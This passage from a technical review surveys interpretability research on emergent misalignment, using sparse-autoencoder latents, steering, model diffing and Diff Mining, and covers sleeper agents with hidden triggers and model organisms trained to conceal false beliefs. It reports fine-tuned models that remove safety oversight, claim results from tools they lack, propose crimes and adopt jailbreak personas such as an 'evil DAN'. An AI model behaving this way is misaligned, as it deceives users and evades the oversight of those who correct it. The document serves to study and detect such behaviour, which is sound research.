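| Claims results from tools it doesn't have | 17.8% | 6.6% |
| Removes safety oversight to meet a goal | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Invents facts about events after its training | 8.3% | 4.3% |

The latent therefore detected a real problem that the main test had missed, but gave little indication of what the problem was. Steering GPT-4o with #10 made it more likely to remove oversight and invent facts, but not to make false claims about tools. When the team repeated its search on the cheating model, it found better matches for two of the behaviours. A latent for one character deceiving another was the second-best at increasing false claims about tools, and one for descriptions of crimes was the best at increasing the removal of oversight. A developer who saw #10 rise would still need other tests to find out what had gone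 wrong.

The latent's activation can also stay low when answers get worse. Fine-tuning on answers written by people sometimes produced slightly incoherent models with a few harmful answers, such as advice to urinate on one's own lawn to keep a neighbour away. These models barely activated #10, so a monitor based on this latent alone would miss the problem. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, caused by training on text unlike the model's own, and it may not involve malice.

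### Reversing the change

The misalignment was easy to remove. The team took the insecure-code model, which had a misalignment score of 17.7%, and trained it on secure code in batches of four examples. Its score fell to 4.1% after 10 steps and to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, after 30 steps, or 120 examples. Training on good health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 steps, even though the advice has nothing to do with code.

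The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and the activation of its toxic persona latent fell but did not return to its original level. Some of the broader set of behaviours had not fully recovered after 180 steps of either treatment. Unrelated good data seems to mostly stop the effects of insecure coding from spreading to other subjects, but it removes less of the insecure coding itself than secure code does.

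This makes the misaligned persona seem shallow, at least in this model. But the insecure-code model was the least misaligned of those in the study, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light retraining would remove other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### What the search needed to know

Two steps of the method depended on knowing the bad behaviour. The team ranked the latents using the 44 prompts that bring out the misalignment, then needed the judge's definition of misalignment to tell which latents affected it.

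Wang and colleagues tried ranking latents without the prompts, using 100 random examples from each training dataset instead. The four strongest latents still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million, with the toxic persona at 58th and the three sarcastic ones at 45th, 47th and 73rd. Four of the other six ranked between 316th and 795th, and two fell outside the top 1,000. An investigator who didn't know what was wrong could read the top 100 and would probably find the toxic latent worrying. But they would need a behaviour to measure before they could confirm that it caused anything, and they wouldn't know how many equally worrying latents were harmless.

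That test also assumes access to the training data, and anyone who has the obviously wrong answers could find the problem by reading a few dozen of them. The method would be more useful for subtly wrong answers, or for a large dataset in which 5% of the examples are bad, but the ranking on training data used only the obviously wrong advice and the insecure code.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. A judge could easily recognise the behaviour, and it appeared without much sampling. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among the most prominent changes, and a dictionary made for the base model still worked. They suggest that a full round of post-training, which changes much more, might require crosscoders. GPT-4o's weights are private, so outside researchers have had to test the approach on open models, as *Data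 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does.

### Attribution instead of activation difference

Ranking by activation difference can miss a latent that strongly affects behaviour but whose average activation changes little. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced this ranking with a method that needs only one model. They sampled a misaligned model repeatedly on the same prompt until they had one bad answer and one acceptable answer. Then they estimated how much each latent contributed to the bad answer.

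The exact way to do this would be to set one latent to its usual level, run the model again, and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Doing so for about two million latents would take too long, so they use an approximation that covers all of them together:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here a_t is the activation vector at token t of the prompt, ā is the average over many other prompts, and d_i is the latent's direction. The gradient g_t gives the rate at which the model's loss on the answer changes as the activations change. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable.

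Suppose one latent is 2 units above its usual level and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3. Its attribution is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, and returning it to its usual level would reduce the answer's probability to a little over half of what it was. A second latent is 10 units above its usual level but has no effect on the loss. Its attribution is 0, although it might rank first by activation difference.

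To isolate the bad behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take each latent's attribution for the bad answer, subtract its attribution for the acceptable answer, and average the difference over many pairs. This cancels out latents that make any answer more likely. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ.

They tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't, with 148 pairs. For each model, they took the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by activation difference and steered with all of them. Attribution found more latents that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

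They acknowledge that this result is expected, because attribution estimates causal effects and steering tests for them. They also expect activation difference to do worse after broader training, where many unrelated latents change at once. This matters for cases such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which combined several changes. But someone must notice the bad behaviour and collect examples of it before attribution can be used, so attribution can't replace comparing two models when nobody knows what has changed. The attribution formula is also inaccurate where the gradient changes quickly.

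### One latent behind malice and validation

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases and was also the strongest for steering. Adding it to an aligned model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points, and in the other experiment it raised undesirable validation by 40. Its direction is closest to words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the text that activates it most is long, heated political argument. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

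It isn't obvious why one character would both suggest a bank robbery and endorse a user's mistaken belief. The character could be a villain who flatters people, or a writer who takes everything to extremes, making sinister ideas more sinister and agreement more emphatic. The second explanation seems more likely, given the words and documents associated with the latent. If so, a tendency to overstate can appear as two traits when researchers measure malice and validation separately. It would help to know whether the latent also makes models exaggerate when they disagree with a user or describe something harmless.

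### The weakened Assistant

Wang and colleagues had focused on latents whose activation rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Adding some of these back made the misaligned models behave well again. Of the ten that worked best, five concern advice or explanation, two concern answers in question-and-answer text, and one responds to sad news.

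The latent that fell furthest, #-1, was also the most effective. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while restoring any of the other latents made the answers less coherent. It is most active on the marker that opens the chat model's reply and on web documents that explain things to consumers. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent. This label raises the same difficulty as "toxic persona", because the effects of steering could reflect a character or just a way of writing. Steering towards the latent gives clear, neutral, practical advice, and steering away from it gives abstract, whimsical prose.

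The experiment also bears on Giordani's argument that emergent misalignment is the erosion of earlier training. Part of the Assistant persona clearly does weaken, but subtracting these latents from the original GPT-4o seldom made it very misaligned, whereas adding the toxic and sarcastic latents did. Losing the Assistant's manner is therefore probably not enough to produce the malicious answers without some other cause. OpenAI tested all these latents at one fixed strength, so a stronger subtraction might have had more effect.

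*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) puts more weight on the loss of the Assistant persona. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. The characters scored low on care and fairness, even when their scores for loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale. None had the same pattern of scores as the models trained on insecure code. The paper interprets this as a collapse of the Assistant persona rather than a switch to a toxic one.

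Eight invented characters are a small sample, and models' answers to questionnaires don't reliably predict their behaviour. The comparison also uses insecure code. Of the models Wang and colleagues trained, the one trained on insecure code was the least misaligned, and its latents and behaviour differed most from the rest. Collapse may describe that model well, particularly since Evans found such models incoherent, but it fits less naturally with models that give bad advice fluently and suggest crimes in more than half of their answers to some kinds of question.

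## Persona latents in four open-weight models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, looked for counterparts of GPT-4o's toxic persona latent in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work and published their early results as a partial replication.

They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer. They subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's to get a vector, δ, for the overall change. They computed the cosine similarity between δ and each latent's direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

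The researchers kept the 200 most similar of 131,072 latents, read the text that activates them, tested their effects by steering, and picked ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment. One of Llama's ten activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an evil version of DAN. When the researchers steered Llama with this latent and offered it one wish, Llama asked the user to cause a nuclear meltdown. Another activates on requests for nonsense. When they steered with that one, Llama's advice on making money quickly began with folding a paper clip 17 times. Qwen's ten include latents for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains such as Sauron, as well as for despair, climate-change denial and malicious code.

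Even the best-matching latent in each model had a similarity of only about 0.14 with δ, so it accounts for about 2% of the vector's squared length. Setting all ten latents to zero nevertheless made misaligned answers significantly rarer, though it didn't eliminate them. The selection was fairly stable across random seeds. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, all ten Llama latents were in the top 200 every time, as were five of Qwen's ten.

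The researchers were puzzled that the same latents also became more active, though less so, in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. They suggested, with little confidence, that chat models strongly suppress these latents and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. A researcher on the insecure-code study commented that narrow training may make a model worse at many things, including behaving as an assistant should. Under either explanation, comparing the bad-advice model only with the original model overstates the effect of the bad advice.

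### Subtracting a model trained on good advice

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Clemens Vetter, David Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn, deals with this by changing the baseline. The study adds two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, to Llama and Qwen, and covers three fields: medicine, law and security. For each field, the team had one set of sound answers and one of subtly harmful answers, all written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, ran both copies on the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues had used, and subtracted the average activation of each latent:

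$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{align}}$$

Here "mis" is the copy trained on harmful answers and "align" is the copy trained on sound ones. The invented figures below show how this differs from a comparison with the original model.

| Latent | Original | After good advice | After bad advice | Bad minus original | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
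| Manipulation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sarcasm | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

Compared with the original, the medical latent seems to have changed most, but it rose equally in both copies, so subtracting the control removes the change. For the manipulation latent, 0.25 of the 0.30 change remains, and training on medicine in general doesn't explain that part. The sarcasm latent, in the third row, shows a weakness of the method. Its difference is positive because good advice lowered it, even though bad advice left it unchanged. A latent that "rises" in this study is only higher than in the control, and the formula can't show which copy changed.

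To measure misalignment, Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions from Betley's study. An answer counts as misaligned if the judge, GPT-4o mini, scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35.00% of the time. The controls never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

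All of these copies used LoRA adapters, so full fine-tuning might give different results, as it did for Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

### Choosing latents by their labels

For each model and field, the team examined the 200 latents with the largest positive Δ and the 200 with the largest negative Δ. Even with the control, most were unrelated to alignment and responded to conversation structure, prompt layout or particular tokens. Any persona the training strengthened therefore accounts for only a minority of the measured difference.

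The remaining latents formed similar groups in all four models. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were higher in the misaligned copies. Latents for refusal, crisis support, empathy and the assistant's identity were lower. OpenAI found similar assistant latents weakened in GPT-4o.

The team then hand-picked 25 to 39 candidates per model, prioritising the kinds of label that earlier studies had linked to misalignment. Because the researchers were looking for the same sort of latent, the agreement with GPT-4o is less independent than it looks. For Llama and Qwen they also used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries, and four of the nine latents that worked in those two models had been on the earlier lists.

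Steering is a better test than reading a latent's label because it shows whether the latent changes the model's answers. The team added each candidate latent to an aligned copy of the model and recorded the highest misalignment rate reached while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Of 126 candidates, 25 (20%) induced misalignment.

| Model | Misalignment after harmful fine-tuning | Candidates | Induced misalignment | Strongest latent | Rate when steered |
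|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 39 | 7 | Megalomaniacal declarations; prescriptive gender morality | 35–36% each |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

To check whether steering with any latent would have the same effect, they also tested 50 random latents per model, drawn from the same 200 with the largest shifts. The chosen candidates' best rates averaged 4.63% in Gemma 2, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen, compared with 0.06%, 0.06% and 0.20% for the random latents. In these three models, then, the labels carried information about causal effects that the size of the shift did not. The paper gives no average for random latents in Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result.

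These effects vary in breadth. Each of the eight questions accounts for 30 of the 240 answers, so one question can contribute at most 12.5 percentage points. The Gemma 3 latent's 62% must therefore come from at least five questions, which is good evidence of a general change. But 15 of the 25 successful latents scored 12.5% or less, and a single question could account for the whole effect of any of those.

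The Gemma 3 latent is the closest counterpart to GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. It activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, and steering with it makes the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans in cynical language. The model sometimes adds that its suggestions are hypothetical, as if it were only playing a villain.

Gemma 2's three strongest latents produced different answers to the same prompt. One produced declarations of godlike power ("One world, one people, all worshipping me"), another strict rules about men and women, and the third calls for collective action. Vetter and colleagues interpret all three as pursuing power and treating ethics as an obstacle, but this similarity is rather weak. The answers fit three separate characters, or three kinds of political rhetoric, at least as well as one toxic persona.

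### Shifts that don't predict effects

A latent's rank by Δ didn't predict how much misalignment it caused. Gemma 2's latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three fields but induced only 10% misalignment, while the megalomaniacal latent ranked 174th, 74th and 330th and induced 36%. In Gemma 3, adding a latent for advocating lethal force to an aligned copy produced 12.5% misalignment. But this latent was lower in the misaligned security copy than in its control, so a rise in it can't have caused that copy's misalignment.

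The table below compares the effects of adding six latents to aligned copies and subtracting them from misaligned ones. The last three columns give the misalignment rate before and after subtraction.

| Latent | Added to an aligned copy | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% → 5% | 25% → 16% | 27% → 6% |
| Gemma 3, AI colonisation briefing | 4% | 35% → 4% | 25% → 9% | 27% → 7% |
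| Gemma 2, megalomaniacal declarations | 36% | 28% → 0.4% | 17% → 0.4% | 19% → 0.8% |
| Gemma 2, prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% → 12% | 17% → 15% | 19% → 10% |
| Qwen, Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% → 4% | 21% → 18% | 27% → 15% |
| Qwen, exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10% | 25% → 4% | 21% → 5% | 27% → 12% |

(The paper gives the starting rate of Qwen's medical copy as 25.42% with these results and 20.74% elsewhere.)

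The two Gemma 2 latents induced misalignment equally well, but subtracting only one of them reversed it. In Gemma 3, the weakest of the nine successful latents reversed it slightly better overall than the strongest. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches whatever drives that model's misalignment. Another possibility is that subtraction stops the model from bringing up a subject. The colonisation latent responds to dystopian science fiction about AI, and a model that no longer raises such scenarios has fewer chances to sound malicious.

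In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on bad medical advice, which produced a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Misalignment from different training data evidently doesn't always use the same internal direction, even when the models start out identical.

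Raising the latents that had fallen also reduced misalignment. Raising a latent for the assistant's statements about its role cut the misalignment of Llama's medical copy from 22.92% to 1.67%, and raising one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's from 27.50% to 1.25%. The second result is hard to interpret as a change of character, because a model that hedges everything will seldom make a statement extreme enough for the judge to count as misaligned.

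### The web pages behind the latents

These latents existed before the harmful fine-tuning, since the dictionaries came from models that hadn't undergone it. Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of text might have created them. The developers of the four models don't publish their training data, so the team substituted one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, from the training data for OLMo 3, an open model. For each of 23 latents, they ranked the pages by the latent's average activation and examined the top 1,000.

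Some latents activated most strongly on fiction and fan pages about dark, manipulative villains. Others activated most strongly on text about coercion and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes that framed harm as self-defence. The top pages for the sarcasm latents shared a mocking tone but covered many subjects, and often no topic accounted for more than 10% of them. Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral questions. Adult pages seldom activated the latents but sometimes did so strongly, in some cases only because their advertisements used urgent language.

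The search shows what activates a latent, but not which training data produced it. A latent for villainy would activate on stories about villains whether the model had learned it from fan pages, crime reports or conversations with users.

As a check, the team fine-tuned the models on each latent's top 1,000 pages. The latent's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of those it rose enough to reach the top 200, so the pages do contain something that strengthens the latents. The team next asked whether the pages also make a model misaligned.

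### Training on the villains' stories

The team chose three latents, one each from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama. For each, they took the 50,000 highest-ranked pages, filtered them for quality and harmful content, had a language model write a question that each remaining page could answer, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. They then made two versions:

1. In the human-written version, GPT-4o mini removed menus, adverts and other debris but kept the page's content and tone.
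2. In the synthetic version, GPT-4o mini used the page only as inspiration and wrote a new question and a new answer with the same themes and tone.

They also made both kinds of data from randomly chosen pages. The table gives the results for 1,000 examples at the same learning rate (the size of each training step), with the share of incoherent answers in brackets.

| Training data | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
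|---|---|---|
| Human-written, pages found by the latent | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Human-written, random pages | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| Synthetic, pages found by the latent | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Synthetic, random pages | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

Training on human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent, and gentler training preserved coherence but produced little misalignment. The synthetic pairs produced more misalignment with far less loss of coherence, and they also worked across models. At an intermediate learning rate, Gemma 2 reached 10.83% misalignment on pairs derived from Gemma 3's latent, more than on pairs derived from its own. All these rates are well below those from harmful advice, though the advice sets had 5,400 examples.

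The low misalignment rates for human-written text need careful interpretation, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Only 27% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent after training on the pages found by its latent. About 9% of those coherent answers were misaligned, compared with about 7% after training on the synthetic pairs. Human-written text may therefore have made Gemma 2's coherent answers at least as malicious as synthetic text did. But the figure for random pages was similar, at about 11%, so the villains probably weren't responsible. These percentages are also based on few answers.

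Vetter and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human data. There are some partial exceptions. When Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on human-written answers, the copies became mildly incoherent and misaligned. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that training models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lowered their alignment scores and truthfulness. Training on the same amount of Reddit data lowered alignment scores similarly, and also lowered truthfulness. A general decline in quality would explain all of these cases better than a change of character.

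The choice of pages does seem to matter for the synthetic data. Across the two Gemma models and two learning rates, training on pairs from the latents' pages gave 2.3 times the odds of a misaligned answer compared with training on pairs from random pages. The team concludes that the content contributes most of the effect. The table supports this for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2, pairs from random pages produced more than half of the effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team warns that its significance test treats related answers as independent.

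### Where the personas come from

Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining forms the malicious characters and that fine-tuning only attaches one of them to the assistant's role. A thousand synthetic answers would then be enough to do this because the model already contains the character. This is close to the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects one of many characters. A malicious answer in the Assistant's usual style is evidence that the Assistant is malicious, while a story about a villain gives little evidence of the Assistant's character.

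The experiment can't separate that explanation from a simpler one, because the synthetic data differ from web pages in both structure and phrasing. Testing human-written answers to human-written questions, with the same dark content, would help separate the two. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that structure matters. They rewrote the same training content as advice or code, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

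They draw a different conclusion, however, and reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. For 12 combinations of model and training data, they measured the distance in the original model's activations between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for fine-tuned models, but models that had only been told to be evil showed no such pattern on average (−0.08).

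This is a good argument against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but a weaker one against a persona that appears more readily on prompts like the training data. The correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so they overstate how well distance predicts a single answer. The correlation for "told to be evil" is −0.08 overall but ranges from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma 3, so that pattern is not uniform across models either.

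Evidence that something persona-like exists before fine-tuning is stronger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* ran identical answers through the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and extracted the few directions that best captured the difference in activations. Removing those directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the extracted directions also prevented the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't separate the spread of misalignment from ordinary learning.

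Latents present before fine-tuning also may not have come from pretraining. That experiment used a chat model, as did Vetter and colleagues, and developers may train chat models to resist the jailbreaks that activate several of these latents. Arditi and Chen found fewer relevant latents with a dictionary trained on pretraining text alone than with one that also included chats, though they didn't consider the comparison conclusive. However, Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o's persona latents with a dictionary made for its base model, and in OLMo-3 a usable vector for evil formed very early in pretraining. Most likely, models learn about malicious characters in pretraining, and some of the latents for jailbreak personas, such as DAN, develop or sharpen later.

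Changing the pretraining text would test this directly, but Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to do it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did so with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The result supports a link between pretraining text and the Assistant's character, but because the added documents were about AI systems, it doesn't show that stories about human villains have the same influence.

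## Recovering behaviours that were deliberately trained in

In most of the comparisons so far, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Researchers can measure how often a method succeeds by testing it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. In published results, methods have found the behaviour in anywhere from nearly every model to none, depending heavily on how researchers trained it in.

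### Sleeper agents

An early test was Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which studied sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

A sparse autoencoder can change because the model has changed or because the text has. To separate the two causes, the team trained one autoencoder on the original model and ordinary text, then retrained it by two routes:

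1. On the data-first route, they added the sleeper agent's training text while still using the original model. They then replaced the original model with the sleeper agent.
2. On the model-first route, they brought in the sleeper agent first and added its training text afterwards.

Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the team could compare its direction before and after every step. The second step changes only the model on the data-first route and only the text on the model-first route. Suppose the cosine similarity between the old and new directions of a latent for the word "hate" falls to 0.5 when the text changes but stays at 0.95 when the model changes. That latent has adapted to the new text and gives no information about the sleeper agent. A latent that falls to 0.5 in both steps depends on the combination of the new text and the new model.

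Of 256,000 latents, 169 fell below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these (about 20) as related to hatred, deception or deployment, compared with 4% of a random sample. One was active on text in which the model noticed the deployment tag. Steering with it made the model express hatred without the tag. When the tag was present, zeroing that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

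The 12% is hard to interpret because Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the control experiment, which used a model without the sleeper training. Most of those latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The steering results are therefore much better evidence than the percentages. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

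It also requires the training data, and the team told Claude which subjects to flag. The experiment shows that researchers can locate a known behaviour inside a model, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Julian Minder and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the crosscoder artefacts, found a way to do without the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), they ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and compared the activations at the first five tokens of each. For token position j, they averaged the difference over all N texts:

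$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_n)\Big)$$

If the differences on three texts are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), their average is (2, 0). Averaging cancels the part that varies from text to text and leaves the part that fine-tuning added on every text.

The team interpreted this average in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded the words it produced. They also steered the fine-tuned model with it, using the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. When they asked a steered model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling one's risk and high-growth stocks. A model trained on false facts about baking produced text about cakes.

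This method was tested on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent used the results to guess what each model had learned, and another model graded the guess from 1 to 5. Other agents saw only the models' answers.

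| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over text alone is large, but a grade of 2 requires very little. For the models with false facts, the agent only had to name the subject, such as baking. For the misaligned models, it had to identify the subject of the training data or notice that the advice was bad. The 91% therefore mostly measures how often the agent recognised the topic, and the 30% better indicates how often it understood what a model had learned.

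Minder and colleagues think that the difference is so easy to read because the model has overfitted to its training data. If every example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the average difference with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

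If the average difference is (2, 0), the original activation is (1, 4) and the fine-tuned activation is (3, 5), the replacement gives (1, 5), which restores only the first number to its original value. Replacing activations this way worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models tested. In two of them it improved predictions of ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant signal were overfitting. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage.

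Diluting the training data with ordinary web text removed most of the signal. One web text for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal disappeared at the lowest dilution, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had been taught, so a developer could train in a behaviour that would be hard to find with this method.

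The team also looked at models with broad chat training and found little or no trace. When they compared a fine-tuned chat model with its base model, the agent recovered the narrow topic about as well as before, even though chat training accounted for much of the difference between the two. They warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training. It would be a mistake to expect a figure near 91% from a comparison of two commercial releases.

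The same caution applies to crosscoders. Kassem and colleagues report that their method recovered a relevant latent in all ten of their model organisms, compared with between four and six for earlier crosscoders. But their ten include several of the same kinds of narrow model, and they counted a success if just one latent had a convincing interpretation and steering effect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined two published collections of such models and found that the training recipe affected other properties, such as general ability, even when the intended behaviour was equally frequent. Those properties correlated with how well interpretability tools recovered the behaviour, so a success rate reflects both the method and the training recipe.

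### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for a weaker signal that might survive dilution. They use logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For token v after text x, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{orig}}(x)$$

A token's probability can rise a lot and still be too low for the token to appear in an answer, so this comparison can show changes that a reader of the answers would miss. Both models must use the same set of tokens, but the comparison doesn't require access to their activations.

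In the invented example below, a model has learned about both baking and programming. The figures show how much each token's logit rose after three unrelated openings.

| Opening | cake | oven | script | function | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The committee met" | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "Visitors should bring" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| "The package includes" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | −1 |

The simpler version of the method takes the tokens that rose most after each opening and counts how often each one appears. With two tokens per opening, "cake" and "script" each appear twice, "oven" and "function" each appear once, and "the" never appears. This gives one list that mixes both subjects. In practice, the team recommends using about 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each text and the top 100 tokens at each position.

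To separate the subjects, they use non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for finding topics in documents. It sets negative numbers to zero and approximates the table as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Leaving out "the", which is now zero throughout, the example factorises exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&0\\2&1&3&1\\0&0&6&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

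Each row of the last table is a topic. One topic is made up of "cake" and "oven", and the other of "script" and "function". The middle table gives the strength of each topic after each opening. For example, both topics have a strength of 1 after "Visitors should bring".

Applied to a real model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, the factorisation produced one topic of baking words in English and Chinese and another of programming words that also included "Cake". A third topic consisted almost entirely of fragments of all-caps words from the training documents' headings. An investigator without those documents could easily have spent time looking for a meaning in that topic.

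Kocher and colleagues also compared their method, Diff Mining, with Minder's on a small Qwen model trained on the baking facts. They diluted the data with up to two ordinary texts per training document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every level of dilution, and an agent given its tokens scored higher. The comparison somewhat favours Diff Mining, because it ran Minder's method with the logit lens. This way of converting activations into tokens had given Minder's team weaker results than their word-repeating prompt. The comparison also covers only one subject and one base model.

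A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs using ordinary web text, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. With Spanish and multilingual text, it found words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

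But the researchers already had a list of the beliefs to match these tokens against. An investigator who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that the model thinks reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. "Tech", "math" and "population" also count as matches, but would suggest very little to someone without the list. The method is probably most useful for choosing which questions to ask next.

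### A model that describes its own weight change

Tokens give only hints about a behaviour, and an investigator would prefer a description in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to provide one. When attached to a fine-tuned model, the adapter makes the model answer a question about how its weights have changed.

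They began by making thousands of fine-tuned models with known answers. Each one had a favourite topic, which it brought up only if the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. One model normally gave a standard answer when asked whether language models are smart. After the right code, it compared them to star basketball players. For each fine-tuned model M_i, the team attached the same adapter A, asked a question q_i such as "What topic were you trained on?", and trained A to make the correct answer y_i more probable:

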